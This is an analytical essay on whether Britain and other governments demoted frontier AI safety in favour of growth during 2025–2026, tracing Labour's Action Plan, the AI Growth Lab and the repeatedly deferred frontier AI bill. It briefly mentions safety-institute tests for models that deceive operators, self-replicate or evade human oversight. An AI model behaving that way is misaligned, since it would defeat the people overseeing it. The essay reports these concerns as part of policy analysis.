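# How governments of different parties turned to AI growth, and what happened to AI safety

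## What does the claim of a retreat by consensus say, and where did governments start from?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on the dangers of frontier AI and founded a public body to test it, and in 2024 the European Union adopted a binding law on AI. From early 2025, governments of the left, centre and right prioritised investment, computing capacity and the adoption of AI across the economy, and gave less attention to the risks of frontier AI. Some of that concern returned in the second half of 2026. That November Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of lawmakers that AI had reached a "tipping point", as the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

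One description of what happened in between is a "retreat by consensus", meaning a weakening of policy that the main parties all accept, so that none of them campaigns against it. This description contains three claims.

  1. Convergence: parties or governments that began with different positions on frontier AI came to hold similar ones.

  2. Demotion: safety fell in priority, and the fall shows in words, money, legal powers or decisions, although nobody abolished the work.

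  3. Agreement as the route: safety lost ground because the parties accepted the change, and not because one party defeated another over it.

Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. For example, a government might make safety a lower priority despite its opponents' objections, or two parties might come to agree on pursuing growth while spending on safety rises.

### What would count against each claim

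Parties have converged only if they differed at the start and are similar at the end. The claim fails if they still propose different laws or vote on opposite sides. It also fails if they never differed much, since two parties that both wanted growth in 2023 and both want it in 2026 have not changed their positions.

*Shifting the UK's AI Focus*, an early 2025 commentary by Natasha Buckley and Pia Hüsch of the defence think tank RUSI, assesses the Labour government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which had just come out. It finds a significant break with the previous Conservative government, which had made safety and security priorities; neither featured prominently in Labour's plan. It also describes the ambition to make Britain an "AI superpower" as one that both parties held. On this account, the parties agreed on growth from the start, and Labour moved away from the Conservatives on safety.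 That is divergence unless the Conservatives later moved as well, so the case for convergence in Britain depends on what they did after losing office.

Evidence against the claim that governments demoted safety would be a larger budget for safety work, a new legal power over developers, or a decision in which ministers accepted less growth for the sake of safety. The survival of an institution is weak evidence either way, because governments can demote safety without abolishing the institutions that work on it. Buckley and Hüsch acknowledge that Labour's plan abolished none of Britain's safety efforts and confirmed the importance of the country's testing institute.

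Their evidence is limited, though. Heywood, writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, records that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked the entrepreneur Matt Clifford how to build a competitive AI industry and get AI into wide use. Because Clifford was asked for a growth plan, the plan's brief treatment of safety is weaker evidence than similarly brief treatment across the government's whole programme would be.

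Some people also apply the demotion claim to public debate in general. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) describes a recent shift in global discourse from safety and ethics towards rapid action and innovation. His own data are 14 texts published by leading AI executives between 2017 and 2025, and he finds growing polarization among those executives after the launch of ChatGPT. The study is useful for understanding how company leaders talk, but it cannot show what governments did.

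The third claim fails if a major party voted against the weakening, promised voters to undo it, or made its position on AI safety a mark of party loyalty, which is what polarization means here. Silence is harder to interpret. Acquiescence means that an opposition party had the chance to contest a government decision and did not. If no bill came to a vote and no minister faced a debate, an opposition's silence reveals little. Even a party that had the chance may have kept quiet because it agreed, or because the issue had low salience, meaning that voters and politicians gave it little weight beside others. Governments may also have reached the same position separately, under pressure from the same companies or the same powerful ally, without any agreement among their parties.

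### Safety, security and the growth agenda

AI safety covers work and rules that aim to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including accidents, misuse and loss of human control. One example is the testing programme of Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI). In the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government told it to look for abilities that might let a model escape human control, such as deceiving its operators, copying itself without help, or adapting when people try to intervene.

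AI security is the narrower aim of protecting the state and the public from hostile or criminal use of AI. For example, in February 2025 Kyle announced a criminal misuse team in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The team works with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and one of its first subjects was the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images.

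A growth agenda is a government AI policy whose stated priorities are investment, computing capacity, adoption and productivity. Labour's AI Growth Zones are an example. Heywood explains that they are meant to speed up planning decisions so that companies can build AI infrastructure sooner. Labour also had a target of twenty times as much public computing capacity.

Safety and security overlap. A test of whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon belongs to both, and the 2023 founding paper placed both within AISI's scope. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* gives the usual account of the difference, which is that safety also covers misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society. Yet when Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*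 (UK Parliament, 2025), included the safety concern that danger might come from the models themselves and not only from people who misuse them. Counting how often ministers use each word is therefore misleading without also checking what work the word covers.

### Why growth and safety can rise together

Ministers usually justify pursuing both safety and growth by arguing that people and firms will not adopt a technology they distrust, so safety work encourages adoption. This argument predates the turn to growth. AISI's 2023 founding paper presented the institute as a way to increase the use of advanced AI in Britain. In May 2024 the Conservative technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that the country was managing the risks in order to seize the economic potential. Kyle, her Labour successor, told Parliament nine months later that none of his growth plans was possible without mitigating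 the risks. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Burnham described AI as a source of jobs and growth and called for humans always to keep control of it.

The argument may well be right, but it is nearly useless as evidence because ministers of both parties made it before, during and after the alleged demotion.

Governments can also staff and fund the two aims separately. Sunak's government announced a large public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, in September 2023, weeks before it launched AISI. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had both researched safety and promoted AI. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the new institute would take over the research and testing, while the technology ministry would keep the work on new public-sector uses and national capability. Ministers could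 then expand one set of work without changing the other.

Safety can take up a smaller share of a government's publications without any cut in safety work. If a ministry publishes ten pages on safety and ten on growth in one year, then ten on safety and forty on growth in the next, the share given to safety drops from a half to a fifth, even though the amount of safety work has not changed. More talk of growth does show a change in what a government wants its audience to notice, and a fall in the standing of safety in official language counts as the weakest form of demotion under the definition above.

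Growth and safety do sometimes compete. Parliamentary time and ministers' attention are limited. A rule that delays a model's release costs its developer money, and a firm may threaten to invest elsewhere. The best test of a government's priorities is what it decided when it could not have both.

### The starting point in 2023 and 2024

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed a declaration at the Bletchley Park summit, north of London, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration opens with the opportunities of AI, then warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether intended or not, and lists problems of control as one source. It also recommends that countries consider a "pro-innovation" approach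 to governance. It contains resolutions and encouragement but imposes no legal duties.

Sunak's government launched AISI on the second day of the summit. Its mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, and it was to test models for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards, effects on society and loss of control. According to its founding paper, the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and bore no responsibility for decisions to release one. It relied on voluntary access, meaning it could test a model only if the developer agreed.

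At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, ten countries and the EU put safety beside two other aims. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), as published by the Australian government, calls safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". Ministers of 27 countries and the EU still recognised that a model might evade human oversight by deceiving people or by replicating without permission, and they planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe.

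Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, made promises of their own in Seoul. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each would publish a framework for measuring the risks of its frontier models and define the level of risk it considered intolerable. If a company could not keep a model below that level, it would "not develop or deploy" it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promises but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Labour, which had since replaced the government that negotiated the promises, added further organisations to the list of signatories in February 2025, according to the update record of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

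The European Union had gone further. On 13 March 2024 the European Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The two members who steered it through, Brando Benifei and Dragos Tudorache, came from the centre-left and liberal groups. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the duties of companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, which include evaluating the models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, and reporting incidents. Even here, supporters presented safety as good for business. Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, said the law would make Europe a world leader in innovation, as DW reported in *European Parliament gives final approval to landmark AI law* (2024). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the rules on general-purpose models were due to start a year later, according to the European Commission's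 *AI Act enters into force* (2024). In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed several of its duties.

The form a retreat could take depended on this starting point. Britain had no legal powers over frontier developers to remove. The Conservatives had decided against legislation, though Heywood mentions widespread rumours that they were reconsidering towards the end of their time in government, and in 2024 Labour promised a law on the most powerful models. Britain could therefore retreat on legal powers only by failing to keep that promise. The EU already had duties in law, so any retreat there can be checked by comparing the text before and after.

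The lopsided vote in Strasbourg also shows that consensus is not by itself a sign of retreat, because broad agreement between parties produced the strongest safety law of the period.

### Who governed, 2023 to 2026

| Government | Leader | Party | In office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Rishi Sunak | Conservative (centre-right) | October 2022 to July 2024 |
| | Keir Starmer | Labour (centre-left) | July 2024 to July 2026 |
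| | Andy Burnham | Labour (centre-left) | From 20 July 2026 |
| EU: Commission | Ursula von der Leyen | European People's Party (centre-right) | From December 2019; second term from December 2024 |
| EU: Parliament | Roberta Metsola | European People's Party (centre-right) | From January 2022 |
| EU: European Council | Charles Michel | Liberal | December 2019 to November 2024 |
| | António Costa | Socialist (centre-left) | From December 2024 |
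| Canada | Justin Trudeau | Liberal (centre to centre-left) | November 2015 to March 2025 |
| | Mark Carney | Liberal (centre to centre-left) | From March 2025 |
| Australia | Anthony Albanese | Labor (centre-left) | From May 2022 |
| United States | Joe Biden | Democratic (centre-left) | January 2021 to January 2025 |
| | Donald Trump | Republican (right) | From January 2025 |

The governing party changed only in Britain, in July 2024, and in the United States, in January 2025, so those are the two places where we can compare rival parties by what they did in office. In Canada and Australia the same party governed throughout, so any change of course happened within it, and we have to judge the opposition's views from its votes and programmes. The EU is harder to classify because von der Leyen headed the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act in 2021 and when the EU amended it in 2026,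 but voters elected a new Parliament in June 2024.

Burnham's arrival also allows a comparison between two leaders of the same party. He replaced Starmer without a general election, since a governing party in Britain can change its leader between elections, as WXXI News explained in *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister* (2026). The party and its majority stayed the same, so voters choosing a different party cannot explain any change in AI policy after July 2026.

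## What did Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan change?

Buckley and Hüsch based their view that Labour had broken with the Conservatives on a single document, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). The government commissioned the plan from Matt Clifford within days of the July 2024 election, and Kyle's ministry at the time, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published it on 13 January 2025. Its 50 recommendations are Clifford's advice. The government's own commitments are in a separate response, which DSIT issued the same day, and the two documents differ on safety.

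### Computing capacity, data, adoption and national champions

The first of the plan's three parts covers the foundations of an AI industry: computing capacity, data, skilled people and regulation. Clifford divides computing capacity into a small "sovereign" share that the public sector owns or allocates, a "domestic" share that private firms run in Britain, and an international share available through agreements with allies. He recommends expanding the sovereign share, a set of public supercomputers called the AI Research Resource, at least twentyfold by 2030. He assumes that by then each pound spent on chips will buy eight times as much computation, so twenty times the capacity would need roughly two and a half times the spending on chips.

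For the domestic share, Clifford proposes the AI Growth Zones, which would offer data centres clean power and quicker planning. He suggests putting them in former industrial towns that already have energy capacity, and on government sites such as Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. On data, he wants a National Data Library to release at least five valuable public datasets to researchers and companies. He also wants the government to assemble a copyright-cleared collection of British media for training models and license it abroad.

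The second part is about adoption, especially by the state. Departments would follow "Scan, Pilot, Scale": track what AI can do, test promising tools quickly and cheaply, then spread the successful ones across the country with central money. Clifford says adoption could be worth £400 billion to the British economy by 2030. The figure comes from *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a report by the consultancy Public First, so it deserves some caution.

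The third part has only one recommendation, the most ambitious in the plan. Clifford argues that the market will not pay for a British challenger to the leading AI companies, so the state should create a unit, UK Sovereign AI, to build "national champions". The unit could invest directly in companies, form joint ventures, find sites for their computers, give them access to public data and help them recruit abroad. His models are the Japanese trade ministry and the Singaporean development board of the 1960s. In exchange, the unit would secure a share of the profits for Britain and some influence over how frontier AI is governed.

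### Safety and regulators in the text

Eight of the 50 recommendations come under regulation, safety and assurance, and only two of those are mainly about safety. Recommendation 23 is to keep supporting and growing AISI so it can expand its research on model testing, the foundations of safety and society's resilience. In it, Clifford also urges ministers to clarify quickly how they will regulate frontier models, and says any regulation should preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" that AISI has built up. Since AISI depended on developers giving it access voluntarily, this could be read as a warning against rules that would damage its relationships with them.

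Recommendation 29 is to spend significantly on assurance, which means checking that an AI system works as its supplier claims. Part of the money would go through AISI's grants. Of the other six recommendations under the heading, four concern regulators, one concerns copyright and one concerns the Alan Turing Institute.

Those four would give regulators more capacity and put more pressure on them to support growth. Clifford wants the government to fund regulators to improve their understanding of AI, and he notes that some gaps in it are urgent. He also cites their Growth Duty, a legal duty to consider economic growth when they regulate, and recommends that ministers require all regulators to report every year on how they have enabled growth through AI, including measures such as how long they take to decide on a licence. If this proved too weak, the government could give a central body a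 "higher risk tolerance" and the power to license trials of AI products. Such a licence would override the sector's rules, and the central body would take on the liability.

The plan's four guiding principles do not include safety. The first is to be on the side of innovators, with every measure tested by whether it helps people trying to do new and ambitious things in Britain. There is no equivalent test for risk. When Clifford discusses protecting citizens from the most significant dangers of AI, he adds that the government must do so "without blocking the path towards AI's transformative potential".

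In the plan's introduction, Clifford judges that the risks of underinvesting and underpreparing are much greater than the risks of doing too much. This sounds more dismissive of AI safety than it is, because he is discussing whether Britain should invest in computers and talent when nobody knows how fast AI will advance, not estimating the chance that an advanced model causes a disaster.

He also treats AI safety as an existing British strength, listing AISI's leadership among four national strengths without which, he says, the plan's ambition "would not be credible". In the third part, he argues that the countries that decide how powerful systems operate, including how safe they are, will have great influence over everyone else, and that a stake in frontier companies would give Britain a say in those decisions. Ministers usually argue for safety on the grounds of public trust, but his argument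 gives the state a reason to care about the most dangerous systems even if they never affect public confidence.

### What the government accepted

In DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), ministers agreed to 47 of the 50 recommendations. They partly agreed to the media dataset and to easier immigration for graduates of top AI universities abroad, and on copyright they pointed to a consultation they had already launched. Keir Starmer endorsed the plan in his foreword as a way to make Britain an "AI superpower". But the commitments marked "agree" varied widely, and three of the answers changed what Clifford had proposed.

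Clifford had asked for clarity about regulation, but on frontier AI the government promised more. Ministers said they would consult on a law to protect citizens from the critical risks of the next generation of the most powerful models, and that they intended to make AISI a statutory body, established by an act of Parliament. They gave spring 2025 as the date. If the government had kept these promises, the January 2025 package would have strengthened safety in law, whatever its tone.

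Clifford recommended that ministers "require" annual reports from all regulators. DSIT recorded its agreement but committed only to "request" them, and only from regulators with significant AI activities. That it softened this recommendation suggests the government was not determined to put growth above everything else.

The third change was to the purpose of the state partner for frontier companies. Clifford wanted it to support companies in return for influence over the governance of frontier AI, which was his reason for linking industrial policy to safety. On the day the plan appeared, ministers agreed to set up the partner and listed what it would offer: computing capacity, data, help with recruitment and introductions to the national security community. Neither that list nor the stated aims, which are British leadership, economic security and benefits for citizens, included influence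 over governance.

### What Labour kept, cancelled and added

Clifford's plan is more comparable to the Conservatives' white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, than to their Bletchley Park summit. In the white paper, Rishi Sunak's government explained how it meant to regulate AI. The plan looks like a reversal if it is compared with the summit.

The white paper gave existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, five principles to apply in their own fields. The first was safety, security and robustness, and the others were transparency, fairness, accountability and the chance to challenge a decision. The Conservatives proposed no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law, and they placed no duties on the developers of the most capable models. Their stated objectives were growth and prosperity, public trust, and British leadership in AI, in that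 order.

Clifford calls this approach a source of strength and advises Labour to preserve it, so the two governments were close from the start on regulating ordinary AI products. Sunak's concern with catastrophic risk developed some months after the white paper, and he pursued it alongside the white paper's approach, through the summit and AISI. Buckley and Hüsch overstate the break if they treat that concern as all of Conservative policy, because growth was also the Conservatives' first objective.

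Plans for computing capacity changed direction twice. The Conservatives funded the first machines of the AI Research Resource, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. They also promised £800 million for a much larger supercomputer in Edinburgh and a further £500 million for the AI Research Resource. In August 2024 Labour withdrew both promises, saying the Conservatives had never set the money aside. Five months later it accepted the twentyfold target, and by January 2026 it had committed £750 million to a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

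| Policy | Conservatives, 2023 to July 2024 | Labour, from July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation by existing regulators | Set out in the white paper | Kept |
| AISI | Founded in November 2023 | Kept |
| Supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge | Funded | Kept, with a target of twenty times the capacity |
| AI for hospital scans | £21 million fund | Kept |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | £800 million promised | Cancelled in 2024, revived in 2025 at £750 million |
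| Extra money for the AI Research Resource | £500 million promised | Cancelled in 2024; new money followed |
| AI Growth Zones | None | Added |
| State investment in AI companies through a dedicated unit | None | Added |

The projects that Labour cancelled were part of the Conservatives' growth policy. Almost everything Labour added was also for growth, and its additions made the state a more active investor than Sunak's government had planned. Labour left the safety work in place, but its additions shifted the balance of policy towards growth.

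Clifford worked on AI policy under both Sunak and Starmer. He had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk research, since 2022. In 2023 Sunak made him one of two representatives who prepared the Bletchley Park summit, and he helped set up the taskforce that grew into AISI. Under Starmer he wrote the Action Plan, then became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities in January 2025 and left that post in the summer.

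Clifford's career is good evidence that both parties trusted the same adviser, and it may explain why a growth plan includes such firm support for AISI. It is weaker evidence that their policies were the same, because a capable adviser can deliver either the summit on danger that Sunak wanted or the plan for industry that Kyle wanted. The difference between those two assignments shows the shift in government priorities.

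### Delivery after one year

DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (January 2026) counted 38 of the 50 actions as met. The department was assessing itself against its own commitments, which were often smaller than Clifford's recommendations. For example, Clifford had proposed a centrally funded service to spread successful pilots, but DSIT committed to "scope the development" of one, which it could do without any pilot having spread.

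The government reported some large results. Ministers had designated five AI Growth Zones and credited them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. The Isambard-AI supercomputer had been running since July 2025. Hospitals were using AI on a third of the National Health Service's chest X-rays, about 2.4 million scans. Adoption was still modest elsewhere. For example, the government's tool for writing up meetings served 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities.

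The state partner for frontier companies had become the Sovereign AI Unit, which had up to £500 million and was chaired by James Wise, a venture capitalist. So far, the unit had given computing time to start-ups and researchers, including a Cambridge group with a model for materials science, and £8 million to a consortium building a dataset for drug discovery. These may be sensible uses of the money, but they do not make Britain home to a company that competes with the leading developers, and they give it no obvious influence over how those developers handle safety.

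Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, announced a new goal in the DSIT review that was not in Clifford's plan. She wanted Britain to become the fastest adopter of AI in the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. The goal makes her priorities clear, but the review includes no measure of adoption and no starting figures for the other six countries, so nobody could use it to tell whether Britain was succeeding. Kendall also announced a unit to study the effect of AI on jobs, a concern that had grown since the original plan.

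### Is safety a condition of growth?

Ministers answered the charge that growth had displaced safety with their usual argument that growth depends on trust. The DSIT review describes safe and trusted AI as "a precondition for growth", and on that view the government does not have to choose between growth and safety.

The plan's text supports part of this reply. Clifford did advise the government to expand AISI, which later received £240 million in the 2025 spending review. He included assurance in the plan because firms hesitate to buy tools that nobody has checked. Buckley and Hüsch are right that the plan gives safety little prominence, but Heywood's account of Clifford's commission suggests that this is to be expected of a growth plan.

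Calling safety a "precondition" nevertheless overstates what the documents contain, because none of the 50 recommendations makes a data centre, a dataset or an adoption target wait for a safety result. Where the plan does state a condition, it places it on protection: the government should protect citizens provided that it does not block progress.

The argument from trust also fits some risks much better than others. A hospital that buys diagnostic software wants to know how often the software is wrong, and a good assurance industry would tell it. The hospital's decision has little to do with whether some future model could deceive its developers or escape their control. If ministers funded safety only to encourage adoption, they would have reason to spend most of the money on product testing. But their £11 million assurance fund was less than a twentieth of AISI's settlement, which suggests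 that they cared about frontier risks for their own sake, even if they mostly defended safety as an aid to growth.

The strongest evidence that AI safety was demoted comes from comparing the government's documents of January 2025 and January 2026. In its 2025 response, under recommendation 23, DSIT promised to consult on a law for the most powerful models and said it intended to make AISI a statutory body. Its 2026 review mentions neither the law nor the statutory status, and dwells on AISI's staff, tests and publications. Meanwhile, the growth promises from the 2025 response had gained sites, budgets and delivery units. By January 2026 it was much harder to argue that Labour meant to pursue growth and binding safety rules together, though the original plan and response had reasonably supported that conclusion.

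### The AI Growth Lab and the Regulating for Growth Bill

Clifford's most deregulatory proposal was a central body that could override sector regulations. He meant it as a fallback in case evidence showed that regulators would not promote innovation by themselves. On 21 October 2025 the government proposed something very similar, the AI Growth Lab. The lab would pilot responsible AI products that existing regulation can hold back, and the government asked for views on whether it or regulators should run the lab (Regulation Tomorrow, *AI Growth Lab*, 2025).

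The lab is a sandbox, an arrangement in which a regulator relaxes some rules so that a company can try out a product. According to a written answer on the UK Parliament website, companies would deploy their products in live markets under close supervision, and the government would use the results to decide which rules to reform. The call for evidence closed on 7 January 2026. That same month, the DSIT review described regulators' annual reports on AI and growth as still to come. Ministers had therefore moved on to Clifford's fallback before trying the annual reports, the milder measure that was meant to show whether the fallback was needed.

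The idea of an AI sandbox predates the Labour government. Patrick Vallance recommended one in March 2023, when he was the government's chief scientific adviser, and the Conservatives' white paper took up the idea. Starmer later made Vallance his science minister. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes called the lab "an excellent intervention" in March 2026, when his party was in opposition, as Hansard's *AI Growth Lab* (2026) records. But he disagreed with part of the government's approach, and asked for a single AI bill covering every sector in place of piecemeal legislation.

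The lab needed a law to override rules that Parliament had made. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced one in her 2026 Mais Lecture. It was included as the Regulating for Growth Bill in that May's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws. Kyle, who had commissioned the Action Plan and was now business secretary, spoke for the bill in a Commons debate recorded in Hansard as *Backing Business to Create Economic Growth* (2026).

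The bill has two main parts. The first creates sandbox powers for the whole economy, which the law firm Pinsent Masons links to the earlier commitment on the AI Growth Lab. The second strengthens the Growth Duty. City AM's *Ministers to be handed ‘statutory powers’ to steer regulator's growth agenda* reports that ministers would be able to define what growth means for different regulators, such as Natural England, the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive. Here too Labour was building on its opponents' work, since a Conservative-led coalition created the duty in 2015 and the Conservatives extended it to the energy, water and communications regulators in 2024.

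Figueiredo (2026), in *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth*, describes companies testing AI tools with fewer safeguards under controlled conditions, and reports that some people worried about the safeguards. The concern is reasonable for a medical device or a delivery robot, because a failed trial could injure someone. But the sandbox powers directly change little for frontier models, because Britain had no binding rules on their developers to suspend.

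The bill reveals something about priorities, because Parliament can pass only a limited number of laws in a session. In its 2023 white paper, the Conservative government expected to place regulators under a legal duty to have regard to the five principles, the first of which was safety, but neither party legislated for that duty. Labour's bill affecting regulators and AI was about growth instead. Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) found no dedicated AI bill in the same programme.

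Andy Burnham took office two months after the King's Speech, and the House of Lords Library considered it unclear how far he would follow his predecessor's programme. On 7 September the new chancellor, John Healey, continued with the Regulating for Growth Bill, committing to use it to introduce sandbox powers that would be ready to use in 2027 (HM Treasury, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*, 2026). The possible uses he listed included delivery robots, autonomous ships, defence technologies and new medical treatments. In his speech that day, he said he wanted to "make Great Britain, Growth Britain again" (Healey, *Chancellor John Healey's Growth Speech 2026*, 2026).

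Other growth measures fared worse after the change of leader. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) listed the Competition Reform Bill, which would have changed how Britain reviews mergers, alongside the Regulating for Growth Bill. By 10 November the competition bill appeared to have lost its place in the legislative programme, and Travers Smith's *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (2026) cites government sources who attribute this to a shift in political priorities. Healey's explicit support for the sandbox powers therefore looks like a choice and not just the continuation of an inherited programme. In September that support was still only a promise, and ministers cannot use the powers until Parliament passes the Regulating for Growth Bill.

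## How was Britain's promised frontier AI law deferred, and did the opposition parties object?

Labour included sandboxes in its programme but never published a draft of its promised law on the most powerful AI models. Ministers postponed the law, first by a few months and then without a date, but did not cancel it. This makes the other parties harder to judge, because a delay gives an opposition much less to vote against than a cancellation would.

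### The promise of 2024

Before the election, Labour had a fairly definite plan. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then the party's technology spokesman, said a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test data, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Another law firm's guide, Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, describes the same plan as giving legal force to the companies' existing voluntary safety commitments.

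In *Kickstart economic growth*, the growth chapter of its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised to make AI safe through "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most capable models. The promise covered a few developers and not the many hospitals, banks and shops that use AI, so it required a much smaller law than the EU's AI Act. It came in a paragraph about helping regulators approve new technologies faster, and the same chapter promised to remove planning barriers to data centres. In 2024, then, Labour saw no conflict between binding rules for frontier developers and a growth agenda.

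The government first showed hesitation within two weeks of the election. On 17 July 2024 the King announced that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The official text, *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), lists a bill for the neighbouring promise on employment rights but none for the sentence on AI. The speech covered more than 35 bills, and Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) noted that ministers had stopped short of proposing a specific AI law.

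The government may have come close to announcing an AI bill in the King's Speech. Nover's *From Sunak to Starmer* reported that it pulled the bill at the last minute and did not say why. Keir Starmer had recently said that AI "must be within a regulated framework", but ministers gave few details of what a law would contain.

### From a draft bill to "any such Bill"

Observers expected a draft by the end of 2024, but none appeared, as the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond recalls in a March 2026 Computer Weekly article, *The upcoming King's Speech*. But in January 2025, two days after promising a consultation for the spring, ministers repeated in a written answer on the UK Parliament website that they intended to deliver the manifesto commitment and put AISI on a permanent footing.

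By early March the bill's expected date had moved to the summer, "if at all". Ministers reportedly wanted to stay in line with the new American administration (Lewis Silkin, *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US*, 2025). On 28 March the junior technology minister Feryal Clark gave a different reason in a written parliamentary answer. She said the government was still refining its proposals, which would be "highly targeted" and would encourage innovation and investment, and that a consultation would follow "in due course" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

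Nathan Critch and Darcy Luke, who study economic policy at the University of Manchester, doubt that Washington was the main cause of the delay, and argue in *The UK in the AI regulation debate* that it followed from Labour's own search for growth. They cite the chancellor's drive to cut regulation, the forced departure of the competition watchdog's chair, and a warning from the government's science adviser that "if you overregulate in fast-moving technologies you kill them". The dates partly support them, since Kyle commissioned the Action Plan months before Donald Trump returned to office. But ministers promised the consultation in the same document that accepted the plan, so in January 2025 they still thought a growth policy and a frontier law could go together. A general preference for growth therefore does not explain the timing of the later change.

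In June another explanation emerged when the Guardian reported that ministers were delaying regulation while they planned a more "comprehensive" bill. Labour sources suggested that it might not appear until the next King's Speech, perhaps in May 2026 (both recounted in William Davey's *AI leadership requires legislation*, Centre Think Tank). But Clark was still describing something narrower on 12 June, when she told an MP that the government was developing proposals for the most advanced systems because they posed "distinct opportunities and risks" (Parallel Parliament).

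Clark's next answers were the firmest of the year. On 2 July, according to Parallel Parliament, she wrote that the government "will introduce AI legislation" and linked it to the manifesto. Five days later, in a reply also on Parallel Parliament, she promised a consultation "later this year". A minister in the House of Lords spoke as if the consultation were already under way, in an exchange in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 21st July 2025* (2025).

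The government never issued the consultation. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Debate* (2025) records that Lord Holmes asked on 17 November when the consultation and the bill would come. The minister replied that the government did not speculate about future sessions of Parliament, and that she could not confirm the timing of "any such Bill". She then defended the existing system of regulators as able to keep up with AI, according to the full exchange in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). In early December Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told a committee of MPs that she would legislate where she saw a need, but would not commit to an AI bill.

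The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 listed 37 bills but included no plans for further AI regulation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called the omission conspicuous, since Labour had repeatedly promised some form of AI law. In practice, the omission also meant a long delay, as the legal publisher Mondaq does not expect another King's Speech before late 2027.

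### How the stated reason changed

In 2025 ministers mostly said they needed time to get the law right. By 2026 they were saying that Britain already regulated AI in the right way, which is a reason never to pass the law.

Two ministers' answers, from June and December 2025, show the change. Ministers of both parties had long held that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the "point of use". Clark made this argument in her June answer but added that the most advanced systems needed a law of their own. In a December debate on AI safety, Kanishka Narayan, another junior technology minister, repeated the general rule and listed the laws on data protection, equality and competition that already applied, but did not repeat the exception. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025) records the debate.

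The exception was still missing on 16 July 2026, four days before Andy Burnham took office. A peer pointed out that AISI could not compel companies to work with it and asked when regulation would come. The minister replied that "we will legislate where we need to" and that the best regulation was specific to its context, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Regulation at the point of use works reasonably well for a biased recruitment tool, because the law can hold the employer using it responsible. It works badly for a model that escapes its developer's control during testing, before any hospital, bank or employer has used it. Ministers could reply that AISI covers this gap, and Narayan told MPs that it had tested more than 30 models and helped companies improve their safeguards. But this useful work depends on companies giving access voluntarily, which is the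 weakness Labour's promise was meant to fix.

Lord Holmes said the government had sided with "the US and Big Tech". Hansen, writing from the Labour left in *Chartist* magazine, later attributed the abandoned pledge to the same companies' influence. Neither offers direct evidence of how ministers decided on the bill. A lack of parliamentary time doesn't explain the deferral, because the government included dozens of other bills in both King's Speeches, and a consultation needs no time in Parliament.

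### How to tell acquiescence from agreement

An opposition party that lets a promise lapse may be doing any of four things, and its record should look different in each case.

| Explanation | What the record would contain |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Statements that the law is unnecessary or harmful, or proposals that point away from it |
| Inattention | Few or no questions about the law, although MPs can ask written questions at almost no cost |
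| Lack of parliamentary time | Attempts to get a debate or a vote, which the timetable or the government blocked |
| Acquiescence | Knowledge of the delay and a chance to contest it, with neither an endorsement nor a serious attempt to stop it |

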